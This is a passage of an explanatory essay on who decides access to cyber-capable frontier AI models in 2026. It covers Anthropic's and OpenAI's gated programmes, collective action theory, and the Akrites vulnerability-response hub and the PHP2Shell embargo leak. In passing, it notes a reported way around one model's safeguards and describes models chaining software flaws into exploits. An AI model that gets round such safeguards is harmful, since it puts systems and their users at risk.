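# Who speaks for scattered and unorganised groups when access to frontier AI is decided

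## How access to restricted AI models is decided, and who is left out

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In 2026 two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, restricted access to some of their frontier models because those models had become very good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. The companies now choose which organisations and people may use such a model first. Each choice is an access decision, which settles who may use a restricted model, when, on what terms and with which safeguards.

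Access decisions matter to far more people than the customers who get access. Most businesses run some open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change. Much of it depends on maintainers, the often unpaid people who decide what goes into a project and fix its faults. Maintainers, the small firms that rely on their code and the public at large are diffuse stakeholders: they are numerous, each has a small or uncertain stake, and no organisation acts for them all. An intermediary may therefore speak, decide or distribute on their behalf in dealings with AI developers. The most prominent intermediary in Anthropic's programme is the Linux Foundation, a US nonprofit that hosts the core of the Linux operating system and many other open-source projects. Whether it should have this role depends on what it does and on who makes the decisions around it.

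### Why developers began to hold models back

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the program or method that uses it. Finding either used to take rare expertise, so many flaws went unnoticed for decades. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its restricted programme, gives examples of what the model Claude Mythos Preview found in a few weeks. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, even though automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. In the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, the model combined several small flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the machine.

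In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent developer, quoted Anthropic's report that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview had done so 181 times. Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention. He then looked up the OpenBSD repair in the project's public code history, confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old, and concluded that the caution was warranted.

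The argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders a head start. The flaws already exist and the new models make them easy to find, so defenders who get a model early can repair their software before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic expected this lead to be short, predicting in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Organisations with access benefit much more from the head start because they can search their own code, while the rest depend on someone else finding the flaws and on repairs arriving before an attacker finds them too.

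AI developers restrict people as well as requests because identically worded requests can have different purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may come from someone who plans to repair them or from someone who plans to attack. If a developer cannot judge the request, it has to judge the person making it, so it needs a way to decide whom to trust.

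### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside launch partners. Ten were large companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and the bank JPMorganChase. The eleventh was a nonprofit, the Linux Foundation. Many of the partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it.

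Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name in the announcement. It described them as bodies that build or maintain critical software infrastructure, and said they could scan both their own systems and open-source ones. That description was almost the only criterion for access that it published in April. Anthropic chose the organisations itself, and it mentioned no selection panel and no way to contest being left out.

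At the launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which pay for running the model. It said that participants would afterwards pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), two efforts to improve the security of open-source code, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts another large family of projects. The credits and the donation are not quite comparable, because the credits are Anthropic's own product, valued at its own price, while a donation can pay someone to write a patch. Individual maintainers who wanted access could apply through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source.

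Anthropic called this a starting point. It promised a public report within 90 days and suggested that, in the medium term, an independent third-party body with members from companies and the public sector "might be the ideal home" for such work.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains more fully why they were chosen. According to Anthropic, a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and from industries with few partners in April, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. The company had prepared the expansion over several weeks with its existing partners, the security industry,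 open-source maintainers and the US government.

By June there was a criterion, and a sensible one if the aim is to prevent the largest disasters first, but outsiders could not check how Anthropic applied it. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted that the company named neither the new partners nor their countries. However, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among the new partners. The published criterion may not have been the only factor. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent the two months since April privately lobbying Anthropic for access.

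### From the June directive to the November pause

A week after the expansion, Anthropic released its next model in two versions, an arrangement that lasted three days. The general public got Fable 5, which had blocks on risky cybersecurity and biology requests, while members of the restricted programme got Mythos 5 without the same blocks.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not comply more narrowly, so it switched both models off for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and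 argued that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig treated the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI and advised developers to consider whether they could establish their users' nationality.

Mythos 5 was back in use by 21 August, when Anthropic opened a new route to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct conversation with a model carries the greatest danger, because someone who receives only a finished product, such as a suggested patch, has little chance to steer the model towards an attack. Business customers could therefore have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, and security vendors began to build the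 model into their own tools. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software, and said it supports joint repair efforts such as Akrites. Glasswing itself would expand "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government".

On 6 October a broader scheme absorbed Glasswing's members. The Cyber Verification Program has three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals may apply, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
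- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems to test them. Only organisations may apply, with up to 75 approved users each.
- Specialized Access covers the testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Only organisations may apply, with up to 25 users each, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used. For everyone else, the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists grounds on which the company may refuse access, including the nature of an organisation's work, doubts about its identity, the legal environment it operates in, the risk that a government could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. This is much more than Anthropic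 had published in April, but the list doesn't show how much weight each factor carries.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its filters for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). This pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which was also reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), mostly proposes legislation and presents the company's voluntary steps as a beginning. For scattered and unorganised groups, the release pause probably matters more than the training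 delay, because a place in a vetted programme and the power to grant one are both worth more while general release is on hold.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI had started earlier and taken a different approach, launching Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. Individuals who verified their identity would get fewer refusals when doing security work, and a small number of teams could ask to join an invitation-only tier with more permissive models. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

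On 14 April, a week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI announced that it would expand access to its cyber tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) compared that with the roughly 40 organisations then getting Mythos Preview. OpenAI justified the wider access in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), arguing that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It said access should instead depend on clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, applied increasingly by software.

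OpenAI offered wide access to its existing models with some obstacles removed, but it still chose who could use the model with the most unusual abilities. That model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, was introduced in the same announcement. It refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI at first limited it to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also gave the model to two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, so that they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

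Later releases followed this pattern. In May OpenAI made the scheme part of a larger initiative named Daybreak, which CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described as more open than Anthropic's but still carefully gated. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Daybreak split into a Blue and a Red tier in August. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported that the Red tier offered a model for finding unknown flaws and developing exploit chains. OpenAI also let security firms put its models into their products, under a scheme set out in its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Anthropic announced a very similar scheme eleven days later.

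In September OpenAI prepared to release its model Astra broadly but reserved the strongest cyber functions for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). That month it also committed $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak, starting in the United States, for defenders short of money: water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. On 5 November OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model that finds exploitable flaws and develops repairs. At first only a small number of approved customers could use it (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

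By December, the two companies had developed similar systems. Each had a public model with safeguards, a lower tier open to people who could prove their identity, and an upper tier for a few chosen users.

### The separate decisions, and who was present

Access to restricted AI models depends on at least five separate decisions, and different parties took part in each.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who else took part, by the companies' own accounts |
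|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Anthropic and OpenAI, each for its own models | Before Glasswing's June expansion: existing partners, the security industry, some maintainers and the US government. Since October: the US government, in Specialized Access reviews |
| On what terms | Anthropic and OpenAI | No outside party mentioned |
| Who learns of findings | Whoever ran the scan | The maintainers of the affected software; other Glasswing partners, where a partner is able to share |
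| When access widens | Anthropic and OpenAI | The US government, for Glasswing |
| When access stops | The developer; in June 2026, the US government | No outside party mentioned |

The terms of access include the price, the security controls an applicant must have, how long the developer keeps a record of what users ask, and what users may do with the results. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood on 2 December, lets members use their access for their own systems but requires separate approval for security work for customers. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants may apply again after seven days.

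Maintainers come closest to being included when they are told about flaws found in their software. Anthropic reported the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws to the people responsible and described them publicly only after fixes were released, a practice called coordinated disclosure. For flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details that doesn't reveal them but lets anyone check later that the company had them on that date. Maintainers of affected projects therefore hear about flaws early, but only those in their own project, and only after someone else has decided to scan it.

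Anthropic did not say which maintainers it worked with before the June expansion or how it had found them. They may have been well placed to know what volunteers need, but other maintainers had no way to find out or correct what they had told the company about matters such as the pace of bug reports.

### Maintainers, small firms and the public

Access decisions affect maintainers even if they never use a restricted model, because every new user who can find flaws is another source of reports. Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a very widely used tool for transferring data. Stenberg was spending hours a day on security reports, and he could not discard them because many were good. Since October, maintainers have been able to apply for Defense Access as individuals. Applying requires a paid plan, a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and the access covers only the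 applicant. Maintainers on the cheapest paid plan must also buy usage credits to run the Mythos model, unless another scheme covers the cost.

Most small firms write little of the software they run, so they need prompt fixes and enough warning to install them. Some, however, are security businesses that compete with the firms inside the programmes. A small testing company with none of the recognised accreditations can still apply for Red Team Access, but it must have been registered for at least a year, have two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply evidence of recent client work. These requirements are reasonable for a tool that can break into computer systems, but meeting them takes time and money, and a large competitor will already have most of the documents.

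The public has nothing to apply for, but it has an interest in hospitals, banks and phones continuing to work and in dangerous models being kept secure. These interests can conflict, because wider access puts more defenders to work but also creates more chances for misuse. People who agree on the aim may still disagree about how much access to allow.

In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations by then, which is about one in a thousand if "hundreds of thousands" is taken to mean 200,000, its lowest reading.

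### Why large groups stay silent

People with a common grievance often do not get together and complain. The American economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a better policy, every member benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member does best if the others do the work.

Suppose a developer is considering a rule on early access. The rule would cost 10,000 small firms $500 each, perhaps for emergency patching, and would bring ten large firms $300,000 each. Getting a hearing would cost $50,000 for a lawyer, a technical report and travel.

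The small firms stand to lose $5 million together and the large ones to gain $3 million, so the rule does $2 million more harm than good. A large firm that pays the whole $50,000 cost of being heard and gets its way is still $250,000 better off, so it will go ahead even if the other nine do nothing. A small firm that pays the same amount to save $500 is $49,500 worse off, so no small firm will act alone, even though the group's total stake is a hundred times the cost of being heard.

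If the firms shared the cost, each would pay only $5. But a firm saves its $500 without contributing if enough others pay, and its $5 is wasted if too few do. On purely financial grounds, contributing makes sense only if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that the firm's own $5 decides the outcome (1 per cent of $500 is $5). Among 10,000 firms that do not know one another, few would put the chance that high. Finding the firms, explaining the rule to them and collecting the money would also add to the cost.

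Olson described ways that a group can still organise. An organisation can offer a private benefit to members only, such as insurance or training, and pay for lobbying out of the dues. A state or a profession can make membership compulsory. Sometimes one member has so much at stake that it pays for everybody, though it will press for what it wants. Any body that claims to act for scattered groups probably relies on one of these methods, and it is useful to know which one.

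Open-source software is an awkward case for Olson's theory. Anyone can benefit from it without contributing, yet volunteers still produce it, for enjoyment, reputation or conviction. Maintainers will clearly work unpaid for a common end, but that may not extend to meetings about access terms. Such meetings offer little of what makes programming rewarding, and the people best qualified to attend already have many bug reports to deal with. The lobbying that Axios described fits the theory fairly well, because the organisations that pressed Anthropic for Mythos Preview wanted access for themselves and so had a private reason to lobby.

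### Three kinds of legitimacy and four roles for an intermediary

If the affected groups will not organise on their own, somebody else may act in their place. Political scientists distinguish three possible grounds for accepting this. Input legitimacy depends on who took part in a decision. Process legitimacy depends on how they made it: whether the rules were public, the reasons were open to inspection and like cases were treated alike. Output legitimacy depends on how good the results are. An arrangement can do well on one ground and badly on another. For example, an unelected committee of experts may have little input legitimacy and still produce excellent repairs.

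Anthropic defends Glasswing mainly on output, arguing that the programme is justified if it gets dangerous flaws repaired in time. Its process improved between April and October, as it gave more explicit reasons for admitting and refusing people. OpenAI's automatic identity checks are stronger still on process, at least in the lower tiers. Both companies are weakest on input. Anthropic set a demanding standard for governments when it objected to the June directive, writing that any government power to block a model should rest on a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its own choice of members in April was a private decision made without such a process.

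How much legitimacy an intermediary needs depends on whether it distributes resources, advises, speaks for a group or decides for it. Suppose a foundation deals with a developer on matters that affect maintainers. It distributes resources if it hands out the developer's credits to projects. It advises if it warns the developer that a volunteer cannot handle 200 bug reports a week, and the developer is free to ignore the warning. It speaks for maintainers if it announces that they accept a 90-day deadline for repairs. It decides for them if it sets that deadline and they must follow it.

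Good advice requires little more than knowledge and honesty. Speaking for a group ordinarily requires a mandate, which is permission the group has given through a vote, an appointment or some other recognised act. Deciding for people also requires accountability, which means they can demand reasons from those who decide, and sanction or replace them. When there are not enough credits to go round, whoever distributes them also decides who goes without, even though distribution looks the most innocent of the four roles.

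*Introducing Project Glasswing*, a blog post by the Linux Foundation's chief executive (Zemlin, 2026), gives the foundation's own account of its part in the project. The role Zemlin claims most clearly for the foundation is distribution. The $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF passed through it, and he presented Glasswing as a way to give maintainers free access to expensive tools that might otherwise go only to "the few with the cash and the headcount". He also argued on maintainers' behalf, describing the strain they were under and predicting that the project would lighten it. He called the outcome "a win-win" for all. The only maintainer he cited was Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel, who had told him in conversation that some AI-written patches were "pretty good".

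Anthropic invited the foundation to join Glasswing as a partner that passes benefits on and argues for the people who receive them. The foundation also had access to Mythos Preview itself from the start. Zemlin did not claim that maintainers had authorised the foundation to speak for them, or that it had a vote on who entered Glasswing. It may well have advised Anthropic, which consulted its existing partners before the June expansion, but Anthropic did not say what any individual partner had recommended.

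## The case for one body acting for many

The Linux Foundation took on a larger role on 25 June 2026, when it launched Akrites, a joint effort to repair flaws in widely used open-source software before attackers can exploit them. The foundation hosts Akrites, with Anthropic and OpenAI as members, whereas in Glasswing it is a partner in a programme that Anthropic runs. Akrites handles the flaws that people find with restricted models, which makes it an intermediary between the companies that scan open-source code and the maintainers who have to repair it. It does not decide who may use those models.

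### How Akrites works

The Linux Foundation (2026) named 19 founding members, counting Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub as one. Besides the two AI developers, they include seven large technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Red Hat), two banks (Citi and JPMorganChase), two telecoms companies (Ericsson and Vodafone) and five software security firms (Chainguard, Endor Labs, RapidFort, Sonatype and Zscaler). The last is the Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language and is the only nonprofit among them.

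Alpha-Omega, the security fund that shared in Anthropic's April donation, provides Akrites' seed money, though the Linux Foundation did not say how much. According to Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, members supply the rest through fees that depend on their membership tier, and each lends one to ten engineers. If all the founders lend engineers, Akrites will have between 19 and 190.

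The core of the project is a shared Security Incident Response Team. Its director, Perron (2026), confirmed on the public mailing list oss-security that the team's work has four steps:

1. Intake: the team receives reports of flaws, many of them produced with AI.
2. Removal of duplicates and validation: it merges reports of the same flaw and checks that the flaw is real.
3. Repair: it prepares a patch, if possible together with the project's maintainers.
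4. Synchronised disclosure: the companies that distribute the software get the patch ready, and the patch and the details come out at the same time.

Perron wrote that the team will not, by default, pass raw findings to a project. Maintainers should get a checked report with a patch attached, through whatever reporting process they already use. Some subscribers wondered whether Akrites would duplicate an existing private list where makers of Linux distributions (packaged versions of the operating system) get fixes early. Perron agreed with another subscriber that the existing list covers only the fourth step, and said Akrites was working to fit in with it.

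Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer, and will see that a fix is released. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said at the launch that some maintainers have not touched their projects in years. The DropTimes' *Akrites Sets Coordinated Model for Open Source Vulnerability Response* reported that online commenters asked how Akrites would define a critical project and what it would do about maintainers it could not reach. The foundation's wording does not cover active maintainers who reject a patch, although some maintainers feared that Akrites would override them too.

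In August Akrites was still building its tools. Its chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, told Poireault that they would run on VINCE, a system for handling vulnerability reports that Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2020, with language models added to spot duplicates and write patches. Experts from member companies were about to audit the platform and try to break into it, and Robinson expected it to start taking automated reports in September. Akrites does not appear to have confirmed that the platform opened, so the case for Akrites still depends on general reasoning and evidence from elsewhere.

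### Fewer channels

The simplest argument for a hub is that it reduces the number of relationships people have to maintain. Suppose 20 firms scan open-source code and 500 projects receive their reports. If every firm deals directly with every project, there are 20 × 500 = 10,000 channels, each with its own contacts, report format and deadline. With a hub, each firm and each project needs only one channel, for a total of 20 + 500 = 520. Adding a 21st firm would create up to 500 new channels without a hub, but only one with it.

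The figure of 10,000 is an upper limit, and the saving depends on how much the firms' projects overlap. If each of the 20 firms used 25 projects that no other firm used, direct dealing would take 500 channels and a hub would take 520. In practice the overlap is large. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, recalled that in May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", because different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. Robinson estimated that about 30 per cent of the thousands of reports he had already received were duplicates.

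Removing duplicates would solve only part of the problem, however. The team behind OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses for encryption, told Poireault that the security reports and enquiries it receives had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. If 30 per cent of those were duplicates, 49 would remain, still more than five times the old number. Maintainers would probably gain more from a hub that checks reports and writes patches than from merely having a single correspondent.

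### Fewer people who know the secret

In Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, an open letter published at the launch, the founders argued that every additional party that holds an unrepaired flaw raises the odds of a leak. A short formula gives an idea of how much. Let p be the probability that any one holder leaks the flaw before the patch is ready. One holder keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, and all n holders keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

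1 − (1 − p)^n

If each holder has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a flaw, the chance that it leaks is about 5 per cent with five holders and 33 per cent with forty.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the holders leak independently, which they may not. If all forty discuss the flaw on the same chat service, a single intruder could expose them all. For a given p, the calculation overstates the chance of at least one leak when leaks tend to happen together. If either everyone leaks or nobody does, that chance is 1 per cent however many holders there are. The calculation could also understate the risk, since people may guard a widely shared secret less carefully, so that p rises with n.

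A hub also contains more than one holder. If forty of the engineers lent to Akrites could read a report, the formula would again give 33 per cent. The hub has an advantage only if it restricts access internally, and its founders did at least write that they had designed the programme first of all to prevent leaks.

### Acting without a vote

Supporters can also argue that such a body doesn't need a vote from the people it affects, because its results justify it. This claim to output legitimacy relies on speed, secrecy and expertise.

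The founders wrote that AI has cut the time it takes to find a serious flaw from weeks to minutes, and that attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its published patch and attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch. A body that had to consult its constituents for a month before each repair would be too slow to be useful. Asking 1,000 maintainers what to do about an unrepaired flaw would also mean telling 1,000 people about it, and at p = 1 per cent a leak would be all but certain.

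People who find flaws often lack the expertise to repair them. Chainguard's security chief, Quincy Castro, told Poireault that banks with access to frontier models had approached the company because they were finding flaws they were not equipped to fix. Volunteers who know the code may lack the time. Rebecca Rumbul, who heads the Rust Foundation, supported Akrites, arguing that the industry had taken maintainers' goodwill for granted for too long and that Akrites promised them money and full-time help.

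The founders also want to measure their success by how many systems have installed a patch, and JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, made the same point at the launch. This is demanding because publishing a patch is much easier than getting hospitals and power companies to install it. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) likewise argues that a flaw remains a risk wherever the affected software runs without the update, and that maintainers usually can't control whether users update. Outsiders will be able to test the argument from results only if Akrites publishes deployment figures.

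This is a good argument for the response team's daily work, but a much weaker one for the rules the team works under. Those rules cover which packages count as critical, how long a maintainer may stay silent before Akrites steps in, and who gets early warning of a patch. Akrites could discuss them in public without revealing any flaws. They also rarely change, so a few weeks of consultation would do little harm.

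### Whether a flaw that AI can find is still secret

Jonathan Corbet, a Linux kernel developer who edits the news site LWN, raised a more basic objection soon after the launch. He wrote that flaws discovered by language models "are not secret", and that treating them as secret might only delay the repairs. On this view, confidentiality made sense when a flaw was unlikely to be found by someone else, but now an attacker with a similar model may already have found it, so the embargo (the agreed period of silence before disclosure) mainly keeps defenders from learning about it.

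The replies to Corbet disagreed about how easy rediscovery is. One developer answered that access to a frontier model will not be enough once the easy flaws are gone, because someone who knows the project has to guide the model. Another, who had sorted through piles of AI-written reports, found very few useful. A third thought a short private period was worthwhile so that maintainers could look for similar mistakes elsewhere in their code. Others sided with Corbet, and one proposed publishing each flaw as soon as possible, with a trial patch that users could apply themselves.

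The leak formula can account for Corbet's objection by adding a probability q that an outsider independently finds the flaw before the patch is ready. The flaw then stays secret with probability (1 − q)(1 − p)^n. Cutting the number of holders from forty to five lowers the risk of exposure by 28 percentage points if q is zero, by 14 points if q is 50 per cent, and by less than 3 points if q is 90 per cent. The case for a small circle thus depends heavily on how often outsiders rediscover the same flaws. The reply about expert guidance is also weaker than it was in June, because models have improved quickly and need less help.

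An incident in October 2026 gave some evidence for both sides. PHP is a programming language used by about 70 per cent of the websites whose server-side language is known. Its developers were about to repair two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reported that close to 100 vendors were preparing for the joint release. With 100 holders and p = 1 per cent, the formula gives a 63 per cent chance of a leak. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reported that on 20 October a user of the forum Hacker News published the flaws' identifiers and the versions they affected.

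According to Lorenc, one of the original researchers told Chainguard on 16 October that something was coming in PHP, and the company rediscovered the flaw that same night, using its own tools and a frontier model with a basic prompt. Chainguard has more expertise than most, and knowing which project to search was a big hint, but one night is still a very short time. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises a related argument by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can build a working exploit from public clues about a flaw, so projects must patch and release faster.

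Chainguard then published repaired versions of PHP at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the agreed time. Lorenc justified this by saying that other vendors had confirmed seeing exploits in use. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, replied that they had seen only probing and attempts. He also said Chainguard had acted without talking to the PHP team. Lorenc said he had notified the group immediately.

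Outside reports confirm the attempts. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded one four days before the patches, and *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies had seen them before the release. Amazon recorded its attempt three days before the forum post, so by then either someone had leaked the flaw privately or an outsider had found it. Still, the PHP security team knew of no working exploit when the patches came out. The embargo leaked but probably still did some good, which is an argument for keeping embargoes short.

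Secrecy can also hide slow work. Constantin (2026) reported in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation admitted it had found one of the two flaws in 2024 and then stalled for months. OpenSSF credits the eventual repair to engineers who had paid time to work on it, which supports the Akrites founders' view that maintainers need more than reports.

A hub might not have much reduced the number of people who knew about the flaws before disclosure. Many of the vendors knew because they had to prepare the patch for their own users, and Akrites would have to tell the same companies before a synchronised disclosure. It has also promised to help critical infrastructure install patches quickly, which could mean telling still more organisations. A hub can reduce how many separate finders hold a secret, but not how many distributors need it. Membership also doesn't guarantee that a company will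 keep the secret. Chainguard broke the PHP embargo four months after signing the Akrites letter, which calls confidentiality "non-negotiable".

### A single point of failure or favour

A hub that collects unrepaired flaws is an attractive target. The founders described an undisclosed flaw in a popular package as, in effect, a weapon. Suppose there are 1,000 such flaws, and any organisation storing some of them has a 1 per cent chance of a break-in each year. The expected loss is 10 flaws a year whether 20 firms hold 50 flaws each (20 × 0.01 × 50) or one hub holds all 1,000 (0.01 × 1,000). But with separate firms there is an 18 per cent chance of at least one break-in a year, which would usually expose 50 flaws, while the hub has a 1 per cent chance of exposing all 1,000 at once.

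Whether that is a good trade depends on how well the hub protects itself. It can afford better security than most of its members, but attackers will try harder to get in. Many small leaks are probably easier to survive than one large one, since maintainers can rush out 50 repairs more easily than 1,000. Storing reports in separate compartments and deleting them soon after repair would limit the damage.

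Favouritism is harder to spot than failure. Five of Akrites' founders sell software security, and early knowledge of a flaw is valuable to a company that sells protection against it. Akrites also has three membership tiers, each with its own level of benefits, according to Poireault. If those benefits included earlier warnings or a say in which packages come first, members could gain an advantage over small competitors without anyone breaking a rule. There is no evidence that this has happened. But with only one hub, a small firm that suspected it would have nowhere else to go. Only the hub would have the records needed to check, so it matters a good deal who controls the Linux Foundation.

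Robinson's plan to publish the finished platform as open-source software would help, because another organisation could then run a copy if Akrites failed or favoured some parties over others. That organisation would still have to win the trust of maintainers and member companies from scratch.

### Rival coalitions

Poireault counted at least five initiatives, including Akrites, announced within about two months, so the industry is presumably not convinced that it needs exactly one body. The other four all have close ties to Akrites.

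| Initiative | Launched by | When in 2026 | Tie to Akrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | May | Both are founding members |
| Athena | Chainguard | Mid-June | Chainguard is a founding member |
| Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) | FINOS, a forum for the financial sector | June | FINOS belongs to the Linux Foundation |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA | July | NVIDIA is a founding member |

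In July, the US government added its own scheme, Gold Eagle, which is to become a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure companies' systems.

Some of this is a division of labour. Máirín Duffy, an engineer at Red Hat, told Poireault that Lightwell, which has $5 billion in backing, aims to help Red Hat's business customers with the package versions they use that are at risk today. Akrites promises to repair the latest version of an abandoned package, which doesn't help a bank still running an older one. OSERA serves a single industry. Companies that join several coalitions may want different things from each, or may be hedging because they can't tell which will last.

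The overlap weakens the claim that there must be only one hub. If there were five hubs, and all 20 firms and 500 projects in the earlier example dealt with each one, they would need 5 × 520 = 2,600 channels. That is about a quarter of the number for direct dealing, so a handful of hubs would keep most of the saving. Duplicates would be harder to remove, because two hubs that receive the same flaw will both send it to the maintainer unless they share their reports, and sharing them exposes the secret to more people. One reply to Corbet suggested, half in jest, that Akrites might become one more competing standard.

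Competition might also make the hubs more accountable to their members, who can leave one for another. But the hubs compete mainly for companies that bring money, engineers and reports. A maintainer who is unhappy with how Akrites handles a flaw can't easily take it to Athena, since the company that found the flaw normally chooses where to send it.

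## The case that a spokesman needs a mandate

People who insist on a mandate hold that speaking for a group requires the group's permission, and that useful work is no substitute. Someone who clears a neighbour's path of snow all winter still can't sign a contract in the neighbour's name. In the same way, even if Akrites repaired every flaw on time, the Linux Foundation would not gain the right to tell AI developers what maintainers will accept.

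A rule change at GNOME, the project behind a popular Linux desktop, suggests what could go wrong when a spokesman lacks a mandate. In July 2026, GNOME revised its security rules because of the rise in AI-generated reports, cutting the time before a reported flaw becomes public from 90 days to 30 (GNOME, 2026). *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the reason for the shorter limit: most GNOME maintainers who repair a flaw during the secret period do so within the first 30 days. Suppose a foundation had told AI developers in June that maintainers accept a 90-day deadline. Many projects might have been content with that, but it would have been wrong about GNOME within weeks, and GNOME would have had to reopen a question the developers thought was settled.

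*Informal Political Representation*, the philosopher Wendy Salkin's 2018 dissertation, begins with the observation that somebody may at this moment be "making agreements on your behalf" or conceding a point that you would not have conceded. Even if the agreement is a good one, the people represented can object that the spokesman gave away something that belonged to them.

### Representing people and looking after them

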